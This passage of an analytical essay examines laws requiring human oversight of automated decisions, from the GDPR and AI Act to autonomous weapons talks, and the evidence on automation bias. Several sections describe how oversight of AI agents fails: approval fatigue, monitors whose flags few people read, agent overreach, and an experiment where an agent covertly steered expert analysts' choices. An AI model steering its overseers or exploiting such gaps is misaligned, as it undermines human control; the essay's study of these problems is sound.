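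Article 41 does not cover recruitment or the selection of candidates, even when a candidate is rejected. Software could reject 990 of 1,000 applicants without breaching it, as long as a person chose among the remaining ten. The rejected applicants could still rely on Article 22 of the GDPR, which applies throughout the EU, including Italy.

### One dismissal under six rules

The table applies each rule to Dana's dismissal, assuming the rule is in force, covers her employer and applies where she works. The last column instead considers a colleague whose records support the flag and whose manager spends half an hour checking them before approving.

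| Rule | Trigger | Dana, after two minutes | Her colleague, after a real check |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: GDPR, Article 22 | Decision based solely on automated processing | Probably forbidden | Outside the rule |
| UK: Data (Use and Access) Act | No meaningful human involvement | Probably covered, but lawful with safeguards, including human intervention on request | Outside the rule |
| California: privacy regulations | Output used without human involvement that meets three conditions | Covered; requires prior notice, an explanation on request, and an opt-out or a human appeal | Outside the rule |
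| California: SB 947 | Employer relies solely or primarily on the system | Forbidden, because nobody corroborated the flag | Lawful; notice still due if the employer relied primarily on the system |
| Colorado: SB 26-189 | System materially influenced the decision | Lawful, but she can seek correction and a human review | Probably the same rights as Dana |
| Italy: Decree 179, Article 41 | Final decision based solely on automated processing | Probably void | Valid under this rule; explanation on request |

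Most of the "probably" entries depend on how a court would view the two-minute review. A short review can still be meaningful. If the flag had said that Dana had not come to work for a month, a manager who knew her could have confirmed it in less than two minutes. But this manager had a score he could not verify from the screen, and it counts against him that he did not look any further.

### The reviewer who changes nothing

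A law that applies only when no person takes part in a decision gives organisations a reason to involve someone as cheaply as possible. Suppose the warehouse company's software produces 1,000 flags a month. At two minutes each, approving them takes about 33 hours, which one manager can fit around other work. At half an hour each, it takes 500 hours, which would occupy about three full-time employees. If both arrangements exempted the decisions from the law, few companies would pay for the half-hour reviews.

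Human review in name only may leave workers worse off than openly automated dismissal would. Dana could contest a decision that her employer admitted was automated. Once a manager has approved it, she may lose her rights to an explanation and a second look, even though the software effectively made the decision in both cases. The approval also makes the manager look responsible for an error that he had no realistic chance of finding in two minutes.

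Legislators have responded partly by describing what a real review involves. California's three conditions and Colorado's definition both replace a vague question about human involvement with several that an inspector can check. An organisation can still satisfy some of them on paper, by sending managers on a short course and writing the power to refuse into their job descriptions. A reviewer expected to read "other relevant information" could just glance at a page that the same software has filled in. Colorado's proposed ban on using automated tools during the review is meant to prevent this, but it would apply only after someone had asked for a review.

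The alternative is a test that employers cannot easily avoid by adding a human reviewer, such as material influence in Colorado or strong reliance in SCHUFA. This covers many more decisions, including careful ones, and employers will object to sending notices about every attendance report that a manager has read. That breadth may also explain why Colorado attached a right to review instead of a ban, since banning all decisions that software materially influenced would put most modern offices in breach of the law. But a right to review helps only if people use it, and in the nH Predict case, the plaintiffs allege that only about 0.2% of patients appealed.

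People who care mainly about the quality of decisions object instead that, apart from the reviewer's check in a particular case, these triggers do not depend on how often the software is right. Article 22 may forbid an accurate flag that a manager approves without checking, yet not apply to a careful manager's mistaken dismissal. Huq would prefer to test the software. But Dana's problem came from a broken scanner, which a test of the software's overall accuracy might never reveal, so someone had to look at the repair log.

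Whether anyone did so has to be established with evidence, so burdens of proof and record-keeping matter as much as the definition of a review. Under Colorado's proposed rules, an employer would have to record the reviewer's identity and training, the evidence available, the times of the review and a written reason for the result. If the same duty applied to the original approval, Dana's lawyer could request the record and see that the approval took two minutes and that the entry included a score but didn't mention the scanner.

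## Laws requiring human oversight, and whether people can do it

Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions made without human involvement. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, allows machines to take part in important decisions but requires that a person be able to overrule and stop them. This requirement covers "high-risk" systems, including software that evaluates workers, borrowers and students. It was postponed for those uses and will apply to them from December 2027. Whether it protects anyone will depend on how people respond when a machine gives them an answer, which researchers have tested with mixed results.

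### What the AI Act requires

Article 14 requires the provider, the company that builds a system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign that oversight to suitable people. The two companies must enable the overseer to do what the last row of the table describes, but neither article places duties on the overseer personally.

| Who | What the Act asks for | What it could mean in Dana's warehouse |
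|---|---|---|
| Provider (Article 14) | A design that lets people oversee the system, in proportion to its risk, its autonomy and its use | The screen shows the idle-time log behind each flag and has a button to reject the flag |
| Deployer (Article 26) | Overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support | The company trains the manager and backs him when he rejects a flag |
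| Overseer | The ability to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system | The manager sees that eleven idle hours look odd and checks the repair log |

*Beyond Automation*, an article on medical responsibility, argues that a clinician also needs enough time, information and independence to challenge an output. Article 26 doesn't mention time, but a regulator could count time as part of the "support" deployers must provide.

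The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watch list. Nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. If each person misses 30% of false matches and their errors are independent, only 9% will get past both. The share could be higher if both make the same mistakes, for example because a photograph is blurry.

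Under draft European Commission guidelines described in Bauer's *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), adding a person doesn't take a system out of the high-risk category if that person can't in fact overturn its output. Bauer, a compliance consultant, points out that regulators will struggle to check this, because they can see that a company has appointed and trained an overseer but not whether she would catch a mistake. Neither article specifies how many mistakes she should catch.

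Two Asian laws that took effect in 2026 are less specific about the overseer. South Korea's AI Basic Act places safety and transparency duties on operators of "high-impact" AI, who must arrange several measures, including human supervision. Vietnam's AI Law bans obstructing or disabling the human mechanisms that oversee and control AI. *Why the future of AI governance depends on human judgment*, a World Economic Forum opinion article, infers that a company might break the Vietnamese law by letting its staff's judgement decline. That reading is a stretch, because letting reviewers' skills decline does not obviously count as obstruction.

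### Green's two criticisms

Laws like these assume that people can oversee algorithms effectively, which Green (2022) set out to test in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*. He collected 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, as Article 22 does. Fourteen stress that officials keep the discretion to depart from an algorithm. The other seven, including the Commission's original proposal for the AI Act, call for "meaningful" human input. None of the seven defines "meaningful" precisely, but they generally call for a reviewer who can overrule the algorithm, understands how it works and weighs all the relevant information.

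Green first argues that people can't do this reliably. Some defer too much to the algorithm. Police in London who were overseeing a live facial recognition system judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Others override the algorithm in harmful ways. American judges often reject a risk tool's recommendation to release a defendant, and they are often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. Green concludes that people are bad at telling good algorithmic advice from bad, so the freedom to overrule it doesn't help much.

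The evidence on judges is harder to interpret than the evidence on police. A match is either right or wrong, but a judge who detains more people may consider releasing a dangerous defendant a worse mistake than the tool's designers did. That would not explain why judges treat Black and white defendants with the same score differently. The failure isn't universal, however. Green also cites a study in which child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their screening tool's errors.

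His second criticism is that an oversight requirement makes a flawed system look acceptable. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court acknowledged that COMPAS was imperfect but let judges use its scores in sentencing, provided they exercised discretion. The developer conceded that the tool could make mistakes and told staff to override it where appropriate. If staff can't recognise the mistakes, telling them to override the tool shifts the blame to them while the tool stays in use. Green would rather make agencies justify a system publicly before adopting it.

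This criticism applies only partly to the AI Act, which also requires high-risk systems to meet standards for accuracy and data quality, so the overseer is not the only safeguard. The rest of the criticism is more serious the more often reviewers fail. If they catch most of a system's errors, a court can reasonably rely on them.

### What reviewers do with bad advice

In a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with recommendations from either a system programmed for fairness or a generic one that discriminated. They were equally likely to follow both, according to the EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), so their oversight didn't prevent the discrimination. The fair system reduced gender bias in the decisions, but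 not nationality bias.

A reviewer who sees one case at a time can't easily notice discrimination. Suppose a tool recommends rejecting 60% of women and 50% of equally qualified men. Each rejection may come with a plausible reason, so the reviewer would have to compare many cases to see that something is wrong. Participants in interviews and workshops also said they put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted, and they asked for better guidance on when to override a tool's recommendation.

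Human reviewers can also miss individual errors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms, each with a suggestion that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced readers fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, so experience reduced the effect but did not remove it. The researchers had invented the suggestions, and a hospital would be unlikely to keep a tool that was wrong in 30% of cases, so the size of the drop may be different in real clinics.

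Bauer cites a third experiment as an example of Article 14 failing. In a randomised crossover study, 40 clinicians looked for torn ligaments in the same 200 knee scans twice, once with AI and once without, two weeks apart. They made 290 mistakes in the 8,000 readings with AI. The researchers attributed 132 of these (45.5%) to automation bias, because the clinician was right without AI but gave the wrong diagnosis after seeing a wrong one from the AI. Some of the 132 may be ordinary inconsistency, since people who read a scan twice sometimes disagree with themselves.

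The same data also provide the best evidence here that oversight can work. The clinicians alone were wrong 12.8% of the time and the AI alone 9.1%, but together they were wrong 3.6% of the time. The clinicians reached the right diagnosis in about two-thirds of the cases the AI got wrong, and the wrong one in fewer than 1% of the cases it got right. Automation bias explains nearly half of the remaining mistakes partly because so few remained.

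The clinicians were bad at noticing when the AI had misled them. Before the test, the researchers had shown them examples of wrong AI diagnoses and told them not to rely on the AI completely. Of the 20 clinicians interviewed afterwards, none accepted that it had misled them. Article 14 calls for overseers to stay aware of automation bias, but a clinician who knows about the bias still has to recognise when it is affecting her reading of a particular scan.

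### When an agent does the work

Someone overseeing an AI agent has far more to check than someone reviewing a diagnosis. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes users who must follow an agent's plans, choice of tools and intermediate results, which arrive faster than anyone can read them. The agent also keeps asking for permission to continue, and after enough requests people stop paying attention to what they approve, a problem the paper calls approval fatigue.

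On 27 October 2026 researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an experiment on how far an AI agent can steer an expert. According to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, a Romanian news report, fifty analysts with experience in causal inference, the study of cause and effect in data, used the agent Claude Code to advise a fictional farmers' cooperative on whether to expand an advisory programme. Each analyst made four choices, each between two defensible methods. One choice was whether to measure productivity by harvest per hectare or per unit of cost, according to The Insider's *Аналитики в 86% случаев принимали решение, к которому их подталкивал ИИ-агент*. A secret coin toss decided which method the agent would argue for, and the agent was not allowed to misrepresent the data.

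The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time. Because a coin toss decided which option the agent favored, the figure would have been about 50% if the agent had no influence. Analysts who had already stated a preference changed it in 60% of cases when the agent disagreed, compared with 6% when it agreed. Afterwards, 77% repeated the agent's arguments in at least one answer, but only 15% said where the arguments came from.

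None of these choices was a mistake, since both options were reasonable and people should sometimes change their minds when they hear a good argument. The researchers had deliberately strengthened the agent's preferences, and they tested only one task. The agent had less influence on the final recommendation; by then, the analysts had a calculated result to compare with a set threshold. Mediafax reports that 54% of analysts backed expansion when the agent favoured it and 36% when it didn't. But the agent's preferences had helped determine how the analysts calculated that result. A manager who reviewed only the last step could apply the threshold correctly and still have little effective authority over the outcome.

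It is also hard to tell from the outside whether someone is overseeing an agent well. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) followed 36 people who were checking an agent's code. They ran tests and inspected the output, but they never produced the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect, and they sometimes misread the evidence they had. The paper therefore measures how well people think they are overseeing the agent, what they do, and whether that is enough to catch the defect. Someone can do well on one of these measures and badly on another, so a regulator who counted the tests she ran, or asked how confident she felt, would learn little about whether she would have found the defect.

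Baum and Laux expect limits set in advance to matter most for agents, but people may set them badly. In the first randomised sample of 94 people in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), those who wrote permission rules beforehand blocked 25 percentage points less of the agent's overreach than those who approved each action. Only 16 people wrote rules, and the true gap could be from 10 to 40 points. A short experiment also favours case-by-case approval, because participants don't have time to tire of it. A security team might write better rules than a first-time user, but the result is a reason not to assume that people can foresee what an agent will try.

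### Where review has worked

Debt cases in Los Angeles show how human review without AI can fail when reviewers have too little time. If a person sued over a debt doesn't respond, the court can rule for the creditor by default after checking the paperwork. Staff attorneys spend about four minutes per case and must check more than a dozen requirements. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment. They found that 4% had defects that should have prevented any judgment, such as a debt too old to sue over, and that in 10% the creditor should have received less.

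The team then built an assistant that checks each requirement and quotes the passage it relies on. They gave it to some of 66 law students, and the rest worked without it. With the assistant, accuracy on the average requirement rose by 5.3 percentage points and review time fell by 25.9%. In the 18 evaluations where the creditor had asked for more than its complaint supported, unassisted students spotted the problem 61% of the time and assisted students 94%.

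The quotations probably explain much of this. A student can check a quoted date against the page faster than she can find it in 55 pages of filings. Worledge and colleagues cite earlier research in which free-form explanations made people rely more on wrong advice, while explanations that pointed to checkable evidence helped them. In an American study of clinicians, explanations didn't significantly offset the loss of accuracy caused by a biased model, according to MDedge's *Systemic Bias in AI Models May Undermine Diagnostic Accuracy*. An overseer may therefore find the repair log more useful than an account of how the software calculates idle time.

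The court experiment gives stronger evidence that AI helps reviewers than that they improve on its work, which is what Article 14 depends on. The assisted students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, but overall they did only slightly better than the assistant would have done alone, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. The students also had ten minutes for each case, so the result might not hold for attorneys who have four minutes.

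In a study of more than 32,000 scans, described in the World Economic Forum article, radiologists overrode an AI tool in about 2% of cases and were right nearly nine times in ten. That is about 640 overrides, about 570 of them correct, and according to the article the tool alone would have missed hundreds of blood clots. The radiologists therefore seem to have added a good deal, but these figures don't show how many of the tool's errors they accepted. The roughly 570 errors they caught would be about four-fifths of the total if the tool made 700 errors, but less than a third if it made 2,000.

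Most of the reviewers who did well could check the machine's answer against evidence it hadn't produced, such as a scan for a radiologist or a court file for a law student. A judge looking at a risk score can't check whether the defendant will reoffend, and the hiring professionals couldn't see the pattern across cases. The mammogram readers are the main exception, since they had the images and still followed wrong suggestions. Access to evidence may not help much if people trust the machine too much to consult that evidence.

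Reviewers also need time to check the AI's output and no reason to avoid checking it. In a hiring experiment, *Check the box!* found that how thoroughly people verified an AI's output affected the quality of their decisions. NaviHealth's case managers had the patients' records, but they said they could lose their jobs for missing a target tied to the algorithm's projections, a risk that training in automation bias would not have removed.

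### Rare errors and large caseloads

Even good reviewers improve the results less as the machine becomes more accurate. The table shows this for reviewers who correct 70% of the machine's errors and wrongly change 1% of its correct results, both rounded up from the rates in the knee study. They spend two minutes on each of 10,000 cases, or 333 hours in total.

| Machine's error rate | Errors | Errors corrected | Correct results spoiled | Net gain | Review time per error corrected |
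|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 700 | 90 | 610 | 29 minutes |
| 1% | 100 | 70 | 99 | −29 | 4.8 hours |
| 0.1% | 10 | 7 | 100 | −93 | 48 hours |

If *e* is the machine's error rate, *c* the share of errors that reviewers correct and *f* the share of correct results they spoil, review reduces errors only when *e* × *c* is greater than (1 − *e*) × *f*. With these figures, the break-even point is an error rate of about 1.4%. Below that, reviewers introduce more mistakes than they remove. Huq would ask whether any right to human review reduces errors, and the answer can change from yes to no when the supplier updates the software.

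Reviewers can lower the break-even point by overriding only when they have strong evidence. The radiologists wrongly overrode roughly 0.2% of results. At that rate, and with the same 70% catch rate, review would reduce errors if the machine was wrong more than about 0.3% of the time. Review may be worthwhile even when it produces more mistakes in total, if a missed error is much worse than a needless override.

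But reviewers probably won't keep catching 70%. At two minutes a case, a reviewer gets through 240 cases in an eight-hour day. If one result in 1,000 is wrong, she sees an error about once every four working days, and the correct results in between lead her to expect the machine to be right. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed in 2005 that rarity alone makes people miss more of what they are looking for. Volunteers searching cluttered images for an object missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one in 100 did.

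Some AI systems produce so much work that nobody tries to review all of it. Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of its AI agents' work each week, and people read about 50 of them, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026). Spending two minutes on each flagged record would require more than 80 full-time reviewers, and they would still see only what the monitors had flagged.

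### Checking the reviewers

Many remedies for automation bias are recommended without much evidence that they work. *Rethinking Cognitive Bias in Human–AI Cognitive Systems*, which maps earlier reviews, found that those reviews generally presented remedies as recommendations or design principles and did not bring together evidence on how well they work. Some experiments exist, but much of the case for the following measures is inferred from the mistakes human overseers make.

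A deployer could make errors less rare for a reviewer by seeding her queue with known wrong outputs and removing them before they took effect. Airports already do something similar, with software that inserts pictures of fake weapons into X-rays of real luggage. If one real case in 1,000 is wrong, adding 20 seeded errors for every 1,000 cases would raise the rate that the reviewer sees to about one in 50. The deployer could also use the seeded errors to estimate her catch rate. If she caught 35 out of 50, the estimate would be 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from 56% to 81%. However, seeding can test only for errors that somebody has thought of. Invented attendance mistakes wouldn't show whether a manager would notice a broken scanner.

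Override rates are easy to publish, but they might become targets, and managers who had to override 5% of flags could do so at random. Like approval rates, they are also hard to interpret without an independent estimate of how often the machine is wrong.

Sampling can supply that estimate. Looking at 10,000 cases for two minutes each takes 333 hours. In the same time, reviewers could investigate about 670 randomly chosen cases for half an hour each. Such a sample is good for finding patterns. If a tool rejected 60% of women and 50% of equally qualified men, a sample of 400 of each would show a statistically clear difference about four times in five. The professionals in the Commission's experiment had no such comparison. Like a small trial, a sample can easily miss rare errors. It also doesn't directly help people whose cases aren't chosen, so Dana would still need a way to appeal.

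Reviewers could also record their own view before they see the machine's. Mitchell and colleagues note that people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own (anchoring). Deciding first doesn't guarantee independence, since the analysts in Anthropic's experiment often abandoned preferences they had already stated. But it leaves a record of who changed their mind and in which direction, so an auditor can work out whether the machine improves or worsens people's decisions. It also slows reviewers down. The law students worked faster because the assistant took them straight to the relevant page, and they would lose most of that gain if they had to read the file first. An organisation could require reviewers to decide first in a random 5% of cases, which would also give staff some practice at working alone.

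Another option is to hide the machine's answer when it is likely to mislead. In the knee study, clinicians did worse with AI than without it when the system's estimate fell within a particular range of uncertainty. The researchers calculated that withholding the diagnosis when it was more likely to mislead than help would have cut automation bias by 41.7%, but they simulated this from the existing readings and didn't test it on new ones. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, a separate simulation, found that withholding poor predictions helps when the person is better than the machine, but that showing every prediction is preferable when the machine is better. A deployer therefore has to know how well its staff perform unaided before choosing.

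Regulators may not need a new law to ask for such measurements, because Article 26 already requires overseers to be competent. A regulator could ask a deployer to show this with results from seeded cases as well as training certificates. If managers at Dana's warehouse caught only three in ten wrong flags, the company would have to give them more time, better evidence or fewer cases.

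## Decisions reserved for people

A rule stricter than the AI Act's would allow only a person to make a decision, however well a machine performs. Few such rules exist, and they differ greatly in how much of the decision they reserve for people and in the consequences for breaking them.

| Rule | Reserved decision | Who must make it | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–China statement, November 2024 | Using nuclear weapons | Humans, with no office named | None |
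| US defence authorisation law for 2025, section 1638 | Carrying out a president's decision on nuclear use | People, through "positive human actions" | None; it is a statement of policy |
| Italy, Law 132 of 2025, Article 15 | Interpreting and applying the law, assessing facts and evidence, issuing rulings | The judge | None in the article itself |
| Illinois, therapy law of 2025 | Therapeutic decisions and therapeutic conversation | A licensed professional | Up to $10,000 per violation |
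| California, SB 1120, in force since 2025 | Refusing, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity | A licensed physician or other competent clinician | Fines; a wilful breach by a health plan is a crime |
| US doctrine of inherently governmental functions | Prosecuting, commanding troops, setting policy and similar tasks | Federal officials | No set fine; agencies may not contract the work out |

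### From nuclear launch to health insurance

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons when they met in Lima. Their statement did not define control or provide a way to verify it. A month later, Congress made it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle that people must act to carry out a president's decision on using nuclear weapons.

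Both texts concentrate on the last steps of the decision. But a president with a few minutes to respond to an attack also depends on the person or machine that concluded missiles were coming. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles in flight. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, judged it a false alarm, partly because a real first strike was unlikely to use so few. He had no authority to launch anything, so a rule that reserved only the launch for people would not have required a person in his job. The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review covered more, promising a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and executing the president's decision.

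Italy's law reserves more of the process for the judge, who must interpret the law and assess the evidence as well as sign the ruling. Software may help to organise the court's work. But the article does not stop a judge from reading a machine's draft before forming a view, and a litigant who suspected this would struggle to prove it.

Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act forbids anyone to offer therapy to the public unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for paperwork and to draft treatment plans that they review and approve, but not to make therapeutic decisions, hold therapeutic conversations with clients or detect clients' emotions. The law exempts self-help material that does not claim to be therapy, so it may not cover an app that calls itself a companion, even if users tell the app what they would tell a therapist.

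California law lets an insurer's software approve treatment by itself, but a clinician must make any refusal based on medical necessity, after considering the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's own history. This law would not have helped Frances Walter, because federal rules mostly govern Medicare Advantage plans like hers, and those rules already required a clinician to review such refusals.

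The American doctrine of inherently governmental functions is the oldest of these rules. Congress defined such a function in 1998 as one "so intimately related to the public interest" that federal employees must perform it. The doctrine restricts the use of contractors, so an agency that builds and runs its own software can argue that it has contracted nothing out. The White House budget office's 2011 guidance is more useful by analogy. It lets contractors develop options for officials unless their work is so extensive, or so close to a finished decision, that it pre-empts the officials' discretion. A program that drafts a complete ruling for a referee to sign in five minutes would have trouble meeting that test.

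### Autonomous weapons

Killing someone is irreversible and morally grave, which seems a good reason to reserve the decision for people, but armies also want weapons that react faster than people can and keep working when the enemy jams their radio links. In March 2003 an American Patriot battery near the Kuwaiti border shot down a returning British Tornado jet, killing its two crew members, after the system classified the jet as an incoming missile. According to the British inquiry, the battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

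US policy allows weapons to kill without a person approving each target. Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Such weapons must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander might satisfy this by deciding before launch that any enemy radar in a certain area is a lawful target for the next hour. The directive also requires realistic testing and, for many systems, approval by senior officials before development and again before use. The deputy secretary of defense can waive that approval when the military need is urgent, and the Pentagon can rewrite the directive without asking Congress.

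A supplier can try to reserve the decision for people by contract. Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, a campaign group's account of the UN talks, describes how the Pentagon pressed Anthropic early in 2026 to change terms that forbid using Claude in fully autonomous weapons without human oversight. Anthropic refused, and the government designated it a supply-chain risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that current systems are not reliable enough, an argument that would weaken as they improved. OpenAI then reached its own agreement, which reportedly bars the company's AI from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". This clause may forbid very little, because Directive 3000.09 calls for judgement rather than control.

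Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN for more than a decade, under a 1980 treaty called the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one can block a proposal. In September 2026 a group of government experts finished a set of elements for a possible agreement. They first had to settle what counts as an autonomous weapon. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the chair recorded that the test is what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. He also distinguished between a group of targets that personnel have picked out and a category within which the system picks. An officer who sends a weapon against a tank formation she has identified has chosen the target, but if she sends it to destroy any tanks it finds in a valley, she has chosen only the place and the type of target, and the weapon selects the tanks.

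Much of the dispute over "meaningful human control" is about whether a person must be in the loop for every strike or whether limits set in advance are enough. The experts' draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), mostly took the looser approach. It called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" through restrictions on the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks. It also required that people be able to shut the weapon down in time, and that the weapon not significantly change its own mission without human intervention.

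Several governments objected even to that wording. Varella reports that at the March session the United States refused the term "human control" and suggested "good faith human judgement and care" instead. Russia accepts human control as a principle but wants each state to choose its form, according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Russia also argued that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm war does to civilians, which applies the argument for better decisions to killing. Turkey stated for the record that the text creates no new legal standard and does not require constant, direct human control at every stage.

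Delegates described the final text as requiring "control and human judgment". Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement to the meeting, had urged them to put "human" before both nouns. Without it, a state might argue that automatic limits count as control. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Russia, the United States and others also secured the removal of references to ethical considerations and to whether a weapon is predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. France said the text still lacked, among other things, limits on a weapon's power to change its own mission parameters.

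The treaty's review conference ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate binding rules. States agreed instead to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the experts will recommend whether the accord should be binding, and that 163 states called for negotiations in October. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, relaying The Guardian, describes Russia as leading the opposition and the United States as reluctant to accept a binding treaty.

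The states that want a treaty could write one elsewhere, as others did when they banned cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China never joined that ban. A rule requiring human control would also be harder to verify than a ban on a type of bomb. Two drones may differ only in whether their software waits for an operator's approval, and an update could remove that step overnight.

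In a working paper, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) suggests drawing part of the line by target. It would prohibit autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly, and restrict the rest to objects that are military by nature. A warship is military by nature, whereas a farmhouse becomes a lawful target only if fighters use it. This restriction is practical because recognising a warship is mostly a question of fact, while working out whether a man with a rifle is attacking, surrendering or guarding his sheep takes much more judgement. However, weapons aimed only at objects would still kill people travelling in tanks and ships.

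### How to choose what goes on the list

In *What machines shouldn't do*, Robbins argues that people trying to secure meaningful human control have failed to ask first whether a machine should produce a given output at all. He would not delegate evaluations to machines, such as whether a job applicant is promising or a parent unfit, because a laboratory cannot check them as it can check a prediction that a tumour is malignant.

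Robbins's criterion is hard to apply because outputs that look factual, such as "high risk" on a parole form, often contain hidden evaluations. Some evaluations are also trivial, and few people would want a law against software that ranks restaurants. The criterion therefore works best for finding which step to reserve for people once a decision counts as serious enough under other criteria.

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), by Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, looks at how much control people give up rather than at the subject of the decision. It defines a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and run its own code beyond predefined constraints. The paper argues that the risks to people grow as they cede more control, and that semi-autonomous systems offer a better balance of risk and benefit. That is a reason to prefer less autonomy, but it does not show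 where to set the limit. An agent confined to a company's test server may be safer than a much simpler program with the authority to cut off people's benefits. Much also depends on who sets the constraints, since almost any agent would count as semi-autonomous if they were loose enough.

Ahn (2026), in *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle*, proposes making the choice in stages. The first stage excludes any use of AI that violates minimum rights, and only the remaining uses are compared on performance. The order matters because in a single weighted score, a large enough gain in accuracy could outweigh a violation of rights. Under the resulting limit, which Ahn compares to the forbidden tree in Genesis, an agent must not take consequential actions outside boundaries that people have authorised. A separate monitor would check each action before it takes effect, and after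 a stop only an accountable person could restart the system. Ahn has not built or tested this design. The monitor could enforce only the boundaries people gave it, so people would still have to decide whether those boundaries include parole.

Some writers doubt that anyone can draw up the list from principles alone. Moor (1979), in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, wanted the assessment to depend significantly on evidence about what computers do and what effects they have. Such evidence can show whether a program predicts reoffending better than a parole board does, but it can't settle whether a prisoner is owed a hearing by people.

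The existing rules and these proposals suggest four criteria for reserving a decision for people: a mistake can't be undone, the decision involves coercion, people disagree about the values at stake, and someone must answer for the result. Granting parole, removing a child from her parents and refusing a loan meet these criteria to different degrees.

| Criterion | Parole | Child removal | Loan refusal |
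|---|---|---|---|
| Irreversibility | Nobody can give back months in prison or undo a new crime | The child may return, but separation or continued abuse may do lasting harm | The borrower can usually reapply or go elsewhere |
| Coercion | The state keeps someone locked up | The state can take the child by force | The lender declines to make a contract |
| Contested values | Punishment, remorse, acceptable risk to the public | What counts as adequate care, and how much risk justifies removal | Fewer, within the law on discrimination |
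| Answerable person | The prisoner and any victim can expect one | The parents and the child can expect one | An accurate reason and a way to correct errors may be enough |

None of these criteria is enough by itself to reserve a decision for people. Automatic emergency braking can't be undone, and drivers benefit from it. Speed cameras can lead to fines with little human involvement. Kidney allocation is both irreversible and morally contested, yet several countries rank patients largely by a published points formula. People argued about the values when they wrote the formula, and patients benefit when it is applied consistently. Parole and child removal are harder to settle by formula, because the relevant considerations may become clear only when someone hears from the particular prisoner or family.

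There is a good case for reserving the weighing and authorising steps in parole and child removal for people. A program could still find old records or help to decide which reports of abuse to investigate first. The EU's AI Act already forbids using software to predict, solely from someone's profile or personality traits, that they will commit a crime, though software may support a human assessment based on facts linked to criminal activity.

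California's method of reserving only refusals for people would not work here, because either outcome can do serious harm and so both need a person. If a machine could close a report of abuse by itself, it could leave a child in danger without anyone having looked at the case. A parole board can do serious harm by releasing a prisoner or by keeping him.

Ordinary loan refusals do not need to be reserved for people. Accuracy standards, an explanation and a review on request would protect most borrowers at much lower cost. The stakes are higher if every lender relies on the same credit score, because a wrong score would then affect every application the borrower makes. Even then, correcting the score would help more than having a bank clerk make each refusal. The case for a human decision is stronger when a lender repossesses a family's home, since repossession involves force and may be impossible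 to undo.

### When the reserved decision is worse

The most serious objection to reserving decisions for people is that they may decide badly, as they did with Flint's water pipes. If people get 12% of decisions wrong and a machine gets 9% wrong, reserving 10,000 decisions for people leads to 300 more mistakes. Someone who agrees with Susienka that certain decisions are owed to people as a matter of dignity may accept the extra mistakes, but legislators should try to find out how many there would be.

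Therapy shows why the comparison matters. In 2025, Michael Heinz, Nicholas Jacobson and colleagues reported a randomised trial, with 210 adults, of Therabot, a therapy chatbot they had built at Dartmouth College. Participants with depression who used the chatbot reported that their symptoms fell by 51% on average, considerably more than for people on a waiting list. The researchers monitored the conversations and could step in, so the result does not show that an unsupervised product would be safe. They also did not compare the chatbot with a therapist. But for someone who can't find or afford a therapist, the waiting list is the realistic comparison, and the Illinois law may leave that person without any therapy.

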